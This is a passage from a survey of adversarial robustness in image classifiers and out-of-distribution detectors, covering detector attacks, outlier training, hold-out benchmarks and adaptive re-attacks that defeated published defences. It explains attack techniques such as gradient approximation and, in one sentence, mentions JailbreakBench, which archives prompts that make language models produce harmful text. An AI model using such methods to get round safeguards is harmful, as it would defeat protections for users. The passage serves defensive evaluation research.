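Several of these detectors also fail without an attacker. The Mahalanobis detector missed 7.3% of unaltered ImageNet pictures but 76.5% of the internet photographs, which earlier evaluations of such detectors had not used. Small changes to the set-up had effects as large. When Song and colleagues replaced the Wide ResNet with a DenseNet, the miss rate of outlier exposure on plain Gaussian noise rose from 0% to 99.5%. Blurring or geometrically distorting the VOC12 and ImageNet pictures, which anyone can do with a photo editor, raised the Mahalanobis detector's misses about fivefold.

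### What adversarial training costs the detector

Song and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a classifier adversarially trained at a budget of 8. The table gives their ImageNet results in per cent, with the ordinary classifier first and the adversarially trained one second.

| Detector | Miss rate on unaltered pictures | Open-world target success under attack |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 24.7 → 72.8 | 100 → 20.0 |
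| Network agnostophobia | 22.2 → 58.6 | 97.1 → 39.7 |
| Mahalanobis | 7.3 → 46.0 | 87.1 → 41.0 |
| Outlier exposure | 31.1 → 68.6 | 100 → 32.5 |
| Autoencoder | 53.5 (unchanged) | 82.5 → 25.6 |
| Deep-SVDD | 58.6 (unchanged) | 99.5 → 41.5 |

Adversarial training made every system harder to attack, but the four detectors that rely on the classifier became much worse at spotting unaltered unfamiliar images. With ODIN, the attacker's success rate fell from 100% to 20.0%, while the miss rate on unaltered images nearly tripled. Song and colleagues plotted the classifier's features in two dimensions and found that CIFAR-10 images formed clearly separate groups in the ordinary network but overlapped with the unfamiliar images in the adversarially trained one. They conclude that robust features carry less of the information needed to distinguish familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

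The 20.0% is easy to misread, because the worst-case miss rate is at least 72.8%. ODIN missed that share of the ImageNet pictures when they were unaltered, and an attacker can always leave a picture alone. It missed only 49.2% under attack, probably because the attack used its budget to reach a particular class. Adversarial training thus took away much of the attacker's choice of label, but an attacker who would accept any false sign did better with unaltered pictures than before the training.

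The autoencoder and Deep-SVDD avoided the trade-off because they do not use the classifier. A robust classifier might therefore work better with a separate detector, though these two missed more than half of the unaltered ImageNet pictures.

A similar conflict has since appeared for familiar inputs. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, compared recent adversarial training methods on systems that abstain when their uncertainty is high. Several methods raised accuracy under attack but made uncertainty a poorer guide to which answers were wrong, so the system abstained on fewer of its mistakes. Their own method trains the network to output both an answer and the amount of evidence for it, and penalises changes in either under attack. They report a better balance between accuracy and abstention, which suggests that part of the conflict comes from existing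 training methods and is avoidable. Their study was not designed to test whether this also holds for unfamiliar images.

### Attacks from both sides of the threshold

An attacker may also want the detector to reject a familiar image, such as a defaced stop sign. Chen and colleagues argued in 2020 that a robust detector has to withstand both kinds of attack. In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022), Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues tested existing defences against both.

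Their attack raises or lowers the detector's score within a perturbation budget of 8 and has no target class. They call it end-to-end, although it is easier to achieve than the two-term objective. It is the more cautious test for a developer, because an image must pass the detector before it can be classified as a target class.

They report the AUROC, the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen familiar image as more familiar than a randomly chosen OOD image. A perfect detector scores 100% and random guessing scores 50%. The figures below are for CIFAR-10, averaged over eight OOD collections. ViT is a transformer network without any defence. ATOM trains on attacked outliers only, while ALOE trains on attacked versions of both familiar images and outliers. ATD is the defence that Azizmalayeri and colleagues proposed.

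| System | No attack | Familiar images attacked | OOD images attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, Mahalanobis score | 99.5 | 13.6 | 49.5 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial training, Mahalanobis score | 77.1 | 42.9 | 52.7 | 23.2 |
| ATOM | 98.3 | 15.6 | 44.7 | 6.7 |
| ALOE, confidence score | 84.3 | 66.4 | 53.8 | 28.7 |
| ATD | 94.3 | 83.7 | 86.2 | 69.3 |

Every earlier method scored below chance when both sides were attacked, with the best at 41.5%, but several defences stayed somewhat above 50% when only one side was attacked. The harshest conclusion therefore rests on the last column, which reports attacks on both sides. Azizmalayeri and colleagues point out that the budget in effect doubles there, because the two groups of scores move towards each other.

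Whether that is fair depends on the system. The same threshold has to work for both signs and logos, and the last column shows whether any threshold could withstand both attacks. The column before it is enough for a developer who is concerned only about logos that pass as signs. If anything, the comparison favoured most of the older methods, which were tested against 10 steps of PGD, while ATD was tested against 100.

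Azizmalayeri and colleagues also found out why one earlier defence, OSAD, had looked strong. Its developers had tested the detector using attacks on the classifier. The detector's AUROC was 81.3% under that test, but fell to 54.4% under an attack on the detector itself. Similarly, classification accuracy was 77.7% under an attack on the detector but 41.9% under an attack on the classifier, so each component needs to be tested with an attack aimed at it.

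### Training on attacked outliers

The most common remedy is to train the system on attacked outliers. In 2019, Sehwag and colleagues added an eleventh, "background" class to a CIFAR-10 classifier and adversarially trained it to put OOD images there. They measured how often attacks starting from ImageNet images reached a randomly chosen target class. Training on 5,000 other ImageNet images lowered this rate from 44.9% to 7.4%. Training on VOC12 images instead lowered it to 15.8%, so some of the protection carried over to a source the network had not seen. These rates exclude images that escaped the background class but landed in a wrong class other than the target. Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images dropped by at most 1 point with one outlier source and 3.1 points with four.

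Chen and colleagues built ALOE on the same two-part objective that Augustin and colleagues used, which trains the network to give every class equal confidence on attacked outliers, but they limited the change to each pixel instead of the total change. They tested it only at a budget of 1, which lets each pixel change by one brightness level. ALOE worked very well on a traffic-sign network, with a miss rate of 0.7% under attack against 97.6% for plain confidence. On the harder collections, the attack defeated the defence. It raised the miss rate from 5.5% to 54.0% on CIFAR-10, and from 62.0% to 92.0% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

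ATD replaces the confidence score with a discriminator, a network that learns to tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. A generator learns to produce outliers that the discriminator classifies as familiar. It produces features instead of whole images, which is easier, and a separate robust network extracts the features of real images. During training, Azizmalayeri and colleagues attack the familiar images and the real outliers but not the generated outliers, since the generator is already trained to make those adversarial.

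The choice of outliers matters a good deal. Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2024), in *RODEO*, found that both ALOE and ATD became much weaker when they replaced the training outliers with digits or noise. They offer a simple model of the reason. Suppose that familiar data form a tight cluster at the origin, that OOD data form another at a point a, and that the developer knows the distance α between them but not the direction. The error to minimise is then the worst case over all directions:

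$$R(f) = \sup_{\|a\|=\alpha} \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f(x),y)\right]$$

If the training outliers all lie in one direction, the best classifier has a flat boundary halfway towards them. It accepts all OOD data on the opposite side as in-distribution, and since half the inputs are OOD, the error is 50%. If the training outliers surround the origin, the boundary becomes a sphere and the error falls to zero. A real developer does not know α, and a small colour image has 3,072 pixel values, so there are many directions that the training outliers might not cover.

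RODEO tries to surround the familiar data with outliers that closely resemble it. It takes a class name such as "screw", finds related terms such as "nail" or "broken screw", and has an image generator alter real pictures of screws to match those terms. A filter removes results that still look like screws. How much these outliers improve on ordinary ImageNet pictures depends on the familiar data. With single CIFAR-10 classes as the familiar data, the AUROC under attack was 70.2% with RODEO's outliers and 69.3% with ImageNet pictures. With medical scans of the head, it was 68.6% with RODEO's outliers and 1.3% with ImageNet pictures. On a collection of industrial products, RODEO reached only 14.9%.

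HALO, from Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025), in *HALO*, changes the objective. For a familiar image x with label y and an outlier x′, its main terms are

$$\mathrm{CE}(f(x),y) + \beta \max_{\delta \in S} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x), f(x+\delta)\big) + \eta\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x'),u\big) + \beta \max_{\delta \in S} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x'), f(x'+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

CE is the usual classification loss, KL measures how much two sets of confidences differ, and u is equal confidence in every class. The objective rewards correct answers on clean images and, separately, answers that an attack cannot change. The developer sets the balance between the two with the weight β. Another term uses an ordinary network's labels to limit the loss of accuracy on clean images.

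These five defences faced quite different tests, so their published scores are hard to compare.

| Defence | Training outliers | OOD test images | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background class | 5,000 images each from one to four of MNIST, ImageNet, VOC12 and internet photographs | The same kinds of source, including ones left out of training | PGD towards a random class, budget 8 |
| ALOE | 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection from the web | Six collections, including house numbers, textures and places | 10 steps of PGD on the detector, budget 1 |
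| ATD | Photographs of food, plus generated features | Eight collections, including digits, birds and flowers | 100 steps of PGD on the detector, budget 8 |
| RODEO | Generated near misses | Nine collections, ATD's eight plus CIFAR-100 or CIFAR-10 | 1,000 steps of PGD and two automated attack suites, budget 8 |
| HALO | TIN597, a set of small photographs | Six collections, including CIFAR-100, textures and digits | 40 steps of PGD on the detector, budget 8 |

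Lyons Keenan and colleagues retrained several earlier methods under the same conditions as HALO. When both familiar and OOD images were attacked, ATD had an AUROC of 95.5% on MNIST digits but 35.0% to 46.0% on the other five sources. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suspect that ATD's training was unstable and overfitted to simple images like these digits. ATD's original score of 69.3% was an average over eight collections that included MNIST. Mirzaei and colleagues obtained nearly the same average, 69.1%, with 1,000 steps of PGD, so a stronger attack is unlikely to explain the lower scores after retraining. Differences in the test images and the training outliers are more likely explanations.

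HALO did best on every source except MNIST, with scores from 48.9% to 77.1%. Its lowest score, slightly below chance, was on CIFAR-100, whose classes are closest to those of CIFAR-10. When only OOD images were attacked, HALO scored 67.5% on CIFAR-100.

In the same test, ALOE did worse than TRADES, a form of adversarial training that uses no outliers, on five of the six sources when both in-distribution and OOD images were attacked. Augustin and colleagues found a large gain from adding outliers, but they attacked only the OOD images, and both they and Chen and colleagues had a far larger pool of outliers. The results therefore need not conflict, but a developer can't assume that adding some outliers will help.

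### Whether these detectors ask the right question

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that these detectors have a more basic problem than weak training, which is that they don't measure whether an image comes from a different distribution. A confidence detector measures whether the classifier is unsure which label to give, and a feature detector measures whether the features are unusual. They trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart and then showed it dogs. The training had not required the network to learn the features that separate dogs from cats, and the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 53.7%, barely above chance. Conversely, an in-distribution photograph that contains objects from two classes makes the network unsure.

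To see how much a better detection score could help, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier directly on the features of familiar and OOD images, an advantage that no real detector has. Even with features from a very large network pre-trained on internet-scale data, the classifier fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC on a hard set of ImageNet-like pictures. No detector using those features could be expected to do much better. These experiments involve no attacker, but they imply that some OOD images would get past a detector without being altered, such as a dog that the network cannot tell from a cat.

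Li and colleagues extend the criticism to training on outliers. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as outliers, recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar but not hamsters or mice, which are closer to the familiar classes. The experiment is an extreme case, since it used just two outlier classes. The background-class results partly answer the criticism, because protection learned from VOC12 carried over to ImageNet. RODEO also partly answers it by deliberately generating outliers close to the familiar classes. Li and colleagues themselves found that outlier exposure improved detection on most of their benchmarks with new classes. Their objection is strongest when an attacker can choose the input, since the attacker can look for whatever the training outliers left out.

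A CIFAR-10 network trained with outlier exposure also lost more than 10 points of accuracy on familiar objects in unfamiliar conditions, compared with ordinary training. Detection scores do not show this drop in accuracy. A sign classifier trained this way could mistake fewer logos for signs but misread more real signs in fog.

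## Benchmarks that hold back attack types and data sources

In the tests compared above, the five defences trained on attacked outliers faced the kind of attack they had trained on, which changes each pixel by a limited amount. A real attacker might instead bend the picture or cover it with snowflakes. Several research groups have built benchmarks to measure how defences cope with attacks they did not train on. These benchmarks use a hold-out design, in which the developer builds the defence with one set of attacks and images, and the evaluators score it on others.

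Evaluators can hold back a type of attack or a source of data. If a developer trained a defence only on small pixel changes, they might test it by warping a stop sign from a familiar dataset. To test it on a new data source, they might apply a familiar attack to photographs of stop signs in fog. A defence can do well on one test and badly on the other. Images of unknown classes, such as shop logos, would also be a new source of data. Sehwag and colleagues used images of unknown classes as starting points, but none of the benchmarks below includes them.

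### ImageNet-UA and its 2019 version

Most robustness tests measure either the largest change to any single pixel, called L∞, or the total change that Augustin and colleagues used, called L2. Neither measures warping well, because moving a sharp edge sideways by one pixel can turn a black pixel white. In the first version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) therefore scored networks on six other attacks. One limits L1, the sum of the absolute changes. Elastic warps the image, JPEG alters it in compressed form, and the other three add fog, snow or a texture called Gabor noise.

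A pixel budget of 8 has no obvious equivalent in snowflakes, so the team calibrated each attack against networks trained to resist it. For an attack A at strength ε, they recorded the best accuracy that adversarial training against A could reach, written ATA(A, ε). The score of a network M is then

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k,M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

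A score near 100 means M does about as well as a network whose developer knew the attack in advance. The attack strengths range from one that barely hurts a network trained on the attack to one that brings that network's accuracy below 25% or produces images that confuse people. OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019), a summary of the work, warns that testing too narrow a range of strengths can reverse the conclusions. For example, one L2-trained network seemed to resist mild warping but failed under stronger warping.

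Kang and colleagues found that training harder against a known attack can make a network less robust to others. When they raised the L∞ training budget from 4 to 32, the score against L∞ attacks rose from 72.1 to 88.1, but the mean score across the six unforeseen attacks fell from 42.3 to 31.8.

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the benchmark under the same title. It now has 19 attacks that do not limit the pixel changes directly. The team designed 18 of them, including four from 2019, and adapted Elastic from earlier work. Each attack has adjustable controls δ, such as the brightness of every snowflake, and the attacker runs PGD on the controls instead of the pixels:

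$$x_{\mathrm{adv}} = A(x,\delta), \qquad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$$

The search method greatly affects measured accuracy. In one comparison, a random search with 1,000 tries per image left accuracy at 74.1%, while the gradient-based search reduced it to 7.2%.

Eight attacks count towards the score: JPEG, Elastic, Snow, Gabor, Wood (a wood-grain pattern), Glitch (shifted colour bands), Kaleidoscope (coloured polygons) and Pixel (blocky, low-resolution patches). The team left the other eleven for developers to tune their defences on. They also replaced the relative score with plain accuracy, averaged over the set **A** of eight attacks:

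$$\mathrm{UA2} = \frac{1}{|\mathbf{A}|}\sum_{A \in \mathbf{A}} \mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_A,f)$$

Here f is the network and ε_A is the strength chosen for attack A. Scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable. Each attack comes in three strengths, and the headline score uses the middle one. Kaufmann and colleagues gave people a multiple-choice test to check that these images were still recognisable. Participants identified 91.2% of the attacked images, against 95.4% of clean ones. Glitch was the exception, at 80.2%, and people marked 16.0% of its images as corrupted or ambiguous, so networks may misclassify some Glitch images because the images themselves are unclear.

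The table gives accuracy in per cent on ImageNet for six of the networks tested. The L∞ column gives accuracy under PGD with a budget of 4.

| Network | Clean | L∞ | UA2 | JPEG | Kaleidoscope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-50, L∞ training | 54.5 | 38.9 | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.7 |
| ResNet-50, L2 training | 56.1 | 34.1 | 13.9 | 39.7 | 0.3 |
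| ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary training | 87.3 | 0.0 | 19.2 | 0.0 | 16.1 |
| ViT-base, L∞ training | 76.8 | 57.1 | 25.8 | 52.6 | 8.1 |
| DINOv2 ViT-large, ordinary training | 86.1 | 15.3 | 27.7 | 14.3 | 46.2 |

The usual L∞ test would rank the two adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks in the wrong order for unforeseen attacks. Anyone relying on that test would also reject ConvNeXt-V2, a newer design with no adversarial training, although it did better than both ResNet-50 networks on UA2.

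An average over attacks is a poor measure of security. The L2-trained network has a UA2 of 13.9%, but an attacker who knows the options would choose Kaleidoscope, which reduces its accuracy to 0.3%. DINOv2's top score of 27.7% may also be inflated. When Kaufmann and colleagues attacked DINOv2 with AutoAttack, a stronger standard suite, its L∞ accuracy fell from 15.3% to 0%, while the L∞-trained ResNet-50 fell only from 38.9% to 33.8%. The eight scored attacks also rely on PGD, so a better search might lower DINOv2's top score too. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), a study of attack software, similarly cautions against using off-the-shelf attacks without validating them.

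Some training methods raised UA2. On the CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark, adding PixMix, which blends training images with intricate patterns, raised it from 41.4% to 47.4% for networks trained with L∞ attacks at a budget of 8. Clean accuracy also rose. A method that learns which noise to train on, to withstand several distance limits at once, reached 51.1%, against 39.8% for L∞ training in the same comparison. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, perceptual adversarial training (PAT), which limits how different the attacked image should look to a person, scored 26.2%, barely above the 25.0% for L2 training. Adding a penalty called variation regularisation to PAT raised its score to 29.5%.

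### When training on one attack protects against another

Variation regularisation comes from a theory of unforeseen attacks by Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*. Let S(x) be the set of altered versions of an image x that the developer trains on, and T(x) the set available to the real attacker. The attacker counts as unforeseen if T(x) contains everything in S(x) and more. The theory splits the network f into a part h that computes features and a part g that turns features into a label. It then measures how far the attacker can move the features:

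$$V(h,T) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\; \max_{x_1,x_2 \in T(x)} \|h(x_1)-h(x_2)\|_2$$

If L_S and L_T are the average losses under the two sets of changes, the main theorem implies that

$$L_T(f) - L_S(f) \le \rho\,\sigma\,V(h,T)$$

where ρ and σ limit how quickly the loss and g can change. The idea is that an attack that barely moves the features can barely move the output.

A developer can't compute V(h,T) without knowing T. The result is useful only if some increasing function s, with s(0) = 0, satisfies V(h,T) ≤ s(V(h,S)) for every feature extractor the developer might end up with. The developer can then reduce V(h,S), which is measurable, to lower the upper bound on the damage from T. Such a function does not always exist. If S(x) contains only the unaltered image, V(h,S) is zero for every network and can't be used to bound V(h,T).

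Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal proved that s exists for distance-limited attacks on a restricted class of linear feature extractors, but they have only measurements for neural networks. In each of four pairings of L∞ and L2 attacks, a straight line with a fairly small slope lay above the values from 315 saved networks. They acknowledge that the bound can be loose and that s may not exist for neural networks in general. The averages are also taken over the training distribution D, so the theorem covers new changes to familiar kinds of image but not new kinds of image.

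Variation regularisation adds V(h,S) to the training objective as a penalty. For a CIFAR-10 network trained against L∞ attacks, it raised accuracy from 2.48% to 12.59% when the attacker could use the best of several attacks on each image, including larger pixel changes, warping and recolouring. Accuracy on unmodified images fell by about the same amount, from 82.83% to 72.91%.

### The average attack and the worst one

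The same three researchers and others then built a leaderboard, *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023), which tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 networks against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, or 180 attacks in total. The attacks a developer has used form what they call a "knowledge set", which may include all the test attacks, some of them or none. No network on the leaderboard had trained on all the test attacks.

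Like the 2019 version of ImageNet-UA, the score compares each network with a specialist. For a network h and an attack P, acc\*(P) is the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained directly against P. The worst-case score is

$$\mathrm{CR}_{\text{worst}}(h) = 100 \times \min_{P} \frac{\mathrm{acc}(h,P)}{\mathrm{acc}^{*}(P)}$$

and the average score replaces the minimum with a mean. The best average score was 67.76, and the best worst-case score was 3.30. A program that guessed at random among the ten classes would be right 10% of the time under any attack, which would give it a worst-case score of at least 10. Every defence therefore had at least one attack against which guessing would have been better.

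Defences rank differently on the two scores. The network with the best worst-case score, trained with PAT and variation regularisation, was not among the top three by average score. When Dai and colleagues trained PAT networks for longer, the average score generally rose while the worst-case score fell, mainly because of the Elastic attack. A developer who chose the training length by average score would have weakened the network against the attack most likely to break it.

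*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) applies the hold-out design to networks adapted from existing ones rather than trained from scratch. It covers 1,440 configurations, trained on six datasets with L∞ attacks only, then also tested with L1 and L2 attacks and ordinary corruptions such as blur. Convolutional networks, an older design than transformers, often did best when first trained on large labelled collections. The test attacks are still similar to the training attack, so these results provide little evidence about robustness to warping or polygons.

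### OODRobustBench and shifted data

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) also held back sources of images in *OODRobustBench*. They evaluated 706 adversarially trained networks, taking 187 from the public leaderboard RobustBench and other published work and training the rest. The benchmark has 23 data shifts. Fifteen are corruptions such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. The other eight are alternative collections, four for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet, such as new photographs of the same classes. The benchmark also has six unforeseen attacks: one with a larger budget, one with a different distance measure, recolouring, warping (StAdv) and two that limit perceptual difference (PPGD and LPA). Each network went through 86 evaluations, about 60,700 in all.

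The team call performance on shifted data "OOD robustness", but the shifted images still belong to the known classes, and the network has no option to reject them. A network could therefore get a perfect score and still label every shop logo as a traffic sign.

The table shows the average drop in accuracy under attack, in percentage points, compared with familiar images and the training attack. The last two columns show a predicted ceiling, in per cent, which is explained below.

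| Networks | Loss, new data | Loss, new attacks | Ceiling, new data | Ceiling, new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ training | 18 | 18 | 66 | 52 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 training | 20 | 42 | 71 | 35 |
| ImageNet, L∞ training | 27 | 22 | 43 | 52 |

Some shifts caused far larger drops than average. The L∞-trained CIFAR-10 networks lost 30 points in fog, 32 under changed contrast and 38 on CIFAR10-R, one of the alternative collections.

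For most data shifts, a network's robustness on shifted images, R_ood, was close to a straight-line function of its robustness on familiar images, R_id:

$$R_{\text{ood}} \approx a + b\,R_{\text{id}}$$

The usual measure of fit, R², was above 0.9, so familiar robustness accounted for more than 90% of the differences between networks. The conference version of *OODRobustBench* (2024) confirms the positive linear link and the number of models and evaluations. The slope b was usually below 1, so the gap between R_id and R_ood widens as R_id grows, which is why the strongest networks lost the most points under shift. Among the 20 CIFAR-10 networks listed in the main results, the most robust scored 27.4 points higher than the least robust on familiar images but only 19.1 points higher on shifted ones.

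The link lets a developer use the ordinary test to choose between similar networks and to forecast how they will do under a known shift. The forecast may not need labelled images from the new source. Earlier work had estimated accuracy without labels by measuring how often two networks agree. Li, Wang and colleagues found that two networks' rate of agreement on attacked familiar images predicts their rate of agreement on attacked shifted images, with an R² of 0.99 on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set for the same ten classes as CIFAR-10.

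However, a forecast for typical networks under chosen shifts does not limit the worst case, and individual networks can fall far below the forecast line. One network, HAT, lost 46 points under Gaussian noise, compared with an average loss of 9, and dropped from 22nd place on familiar images to 57th overall. The networks that departed from the line were also mostly high-performing ones, which developers are most likely to choose.

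A link can also hold for every shift in a benchmark and fail for the next one. In the tests of unforeseen attacks, robustness to the training attack predicted robustness to larger budgets and other distance measures fairly well, with R² above 0.7, but for L∞-trained CIFAR-10 networks, R² was close to zero for StAdv and LPA. If the benchmark had left out attacks like these two, the link would have seemed to hold for unforeseen attacks in general. An attacker can look for other changes that the link doesn't cover, and the regression doesn't show how many there are or how much damage they do.

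*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) shows theoretically that training on adversarial perturbations can either help or harm performance on shifted data, depending on how easily the features separate the classes and how strongly misleading features correlate with the right answer in the training data. A linear relationship found on one set of collections might therefore change on another.

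The ceilings in the table come from extending each line to a network with perfect robustness on familiar images. A 43% ceiling suggests that better scores on the ordinary ImageNet test will not be enough, but it is an extrapolation, not a mathematical limit. Under the new attacks, three existing training methods did 9 to 16 points better than their lines predicted. Only a stronger attack could show whether this is real progress or whether the attacks worked badly against those networks.

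The benchmark also never tests new attacks on new data. It pairs new data only with the attack used in training, and new attacks only with familiar images. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, tested more than 100,000 models without adversarial attacks and found that several shifts at once usually reduced performance more than a single shift did. An attacker who warps a foggy photo of a sign may therefore succeed more often than either test suggests. Averaging results over severity can also mislead. *CNS-Bench* (2025) gradually increased effects such as snow in ImageNet-style pictures and found that the ranking of classifiers can change with severity.

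### What happens once the test is public

The main objection to all these benchmarks is that a hold-out set does not stay unseen for long once it is published. Kaufmann and colleagues forbid defenders to use the scored attacks, but the code is public and the rule relies on developers' honesty. Four of the eight scored attacks (JPEG, Elastic, Snow and Gabor) were already in the 2019 version, so developers had four years to study them.

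*OODRobustBench* shows how easily a defence's training can overlap with the test attacks without any cheating. A PAT network had 48.4% accuracy against the four recolouring, warping and perceptual attacks, while ordinary adversarial training gave 19.1%. But PAT trains on attacks limited by the same perceptual measure as two of those four, and another defence had trained on warping and recolouring directly. Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that such defences gain partly because the attacks were "no longer unforeseen". Even a developer who never trains on the test attacks can fit a defence to them by trying twenty versions and publishing the one with the best score.

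Reserving separate attacks for tuning, as ImageNet-UA does, deals with that second problem only if the tuning attacks differ enough from the test attacks. Some are similar. Whirlpool, a tuning attack, moves pixels around much as Elastic does, and Polkadot adds coloured circles where Kaleidoscope adds coloured polygons. *MultiRobustBench* instead lists the share of test attacks each defence has seen, which was 8.84% for the defence with the best average score and 11.60% for the one with the best worst-case score. This share shows direct overlap, but it does not count unseen attacks that closely resemble seen ones.

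A third answer is to keep adding attacks, which Dai and colleagues plan to do. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* describes JailbreakBench, a more open version of this approach that tests whether attackers can make language models produce harmful text. It accepts any attack, including ones designed for a particular defence, and archives the successful prompts so that others can reproduce the results. ANLI, a language test described in the survey *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), replaces the test items. People write examples that fool a current model, then repeat the process with later models.

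New attacks are the best of these remedies, because developers can't train on attacks that don't exist yet. But the benefit lasts only until the attacks are published, and scores from different years are comparable only if someone reruns the old defences on the new attacks, which takes a lot of computation. Dai and colleagues limited their leaderboard to CIFAR-10 because running 180 attacks on large ImageNet networks would have taken too much computing time. People also tend to invent variations on attacks they already know, so even a benchmark updated every year may miss an attack that a determined adversary finds.

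## Repeat tests of published defences by stronger attackers

A benchmark runs the same attacks on every defence, while a determined adversary studies one defence to find its weak point. Researchers have imitated that adversary by attacking published defences again, using knowledge of how each one works, and comparing the new results with the published ones. The network and the budget stay the same, so a fall in accuracy shows how far the first test overstated the defence's robustness.

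### What the repeat tests found

An adaptive attack is one designed for a particular defence. Carlini and Wagner showed that adaptive attackers could evade ten proposed methods of detecting adversarial examples, as *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), they and Athalye examined the nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, that were claimed to withstand a white-box attacker but had no proof. They defeated six completely and one partly, but could not reduce the robustness claimed for the other two, both forms of adversarial training.

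The share of developers who ran adaptive attacks on their own defences rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, according to Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. The team still weakened all 13 of the recent defences it attacked, using only well-known techniques. The developers of 12 of the defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

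The table gives accuracy under attack, in per cent, for seven defences from the two studies. The budget is the same within each row but varies between rows.

| Defence | Published test | Repeat test | Main fault in the published test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse encoding of pixels, with adversarial training | 80 | 30 | Gradients gave no useful direction |
| Random resizing and padding of the image | 32.8 | 0 | The attack covered only a few random settings |
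| Network that keeps only the strongest signals in each layer, with adversarial training | 50 | 0.2 | Gradients held only over tiny distances |
| Several networks trained to disagree | 48.4 | 0 | Too few steps, and steps too small |
| Several networks combined by an error-correcting code | 57 | under 5 | Numerical errors spoiled the gradients |
| Averaging over blends with other images | about 57 | 43.9 | The attack averaged several failed attempts |
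| A separate detector for each class | 55 | 37 | The attack pursued the wrong objective |

Some of these defences did worse than the adversarial training they were meant to improve. For example, the coarse encoding kept 30% accuracy, while plain adversarial training kept 47% at the same budget. Tramèr and colleagues explain that a network trained on a weak attack does not learn to resist strong adversarial examples, because its training never includes them. A faulty attack can therefore weaken the defence as well as make its test unreliable.

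### Four recurring faults

The most common fault in 2018 was an uninformative gradient, which gives PGD no direction to follow. The coarse encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of binary values, and a small change to the pixel has no effect unless it flips one of them. The gradient is therefore zero or undefined almost everywhere, even though harmful changes still exist. Athalye and colleagues call such gradients obfuscated.

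Their remedy is to calculate the gradient as if the troublesome step were smooth. If a defence applies a step g to the image before the classifier f, and g(x) stays close to x, the attacker can use the approximation

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\,\big|_{z=g(x)}$$

The attacker uses this only to choose a direction. The altered image still has to fool the real defence, with g in place.

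Randomness spoils gradients in another way. If the defence resizes every image at random, a gradient calculated for one size may be wrong for the next. The attacker can average over n random transformations t₁ to tₙ instead:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\left[f(t(x))\right] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

The developers of the resizing defence dismissed an attack over a larger set of random settings as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack by averaging over the random settings, and accuracy fell to zero.

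A second fault is to stop the attack too early. In the original test, the networks trained to disagree had a reported accuracy of 48.4% against ten steps of PGD. Tramèr and colleagues made each step three times as large, and accuracy fell to 26%. It fell to 20% with 50 steps and 10% with 250, after which more steps made no difference. Running the attack three times from different random starts lowered accuracy to 7%. They then switched to an attack that starts with a badly distorted, misclassified image and moves back towards the original. This lowered accuracy to 5%, and repeating it a few times lowered accuracy to 0%.

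The third fault is to attack the wrong component, or to give the attack the wrong objective. One detector added random noise to each image and rejected the image if its class scores changed unusually. Its developers reported that it caught 71.4% of adversarial examples. Ordinary attacks were easy to catch because they produced images whose scores showed abnormally high confidence or were abnormally sensitive to noise. Tramèr and colleagues made the altered image's scores match those of a real image from another class and kept them stable under noise. The detector caught none of these images. Repeat tests of OOD detectors, described earlier, found the same fault in evaluations that had attacked only the classifier.

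The last fault is relying on a fixed set of attacks. Many of the 13 developers had reused an attack that defeated an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own. The same fault has since appeared in privacy research. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) examines defences meant to stop an attacker from reconstructing a network's training data. Developers had changed the gradients that these attacks use, but still tested with fixed attacks and settings. Simple adaptations of the attacks recovered substantially more of the private data.

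### Checks on the attack

Several checks can reveal that an attack is not working properly. The first five below come from Athalye and colleagues, and Tramèr and colleagues used the last one repeatedly.

| Check | Sign of a faulty attack | What a clean result cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the budget | Success stays below 100% | The attack finds large changes but misses small ones |
| Increase the budget | Success does not rise | The attack is too weak at every budget |
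| Compare with a one-step attack | One step does better than many | Both attacks fail because they use the same gradients |
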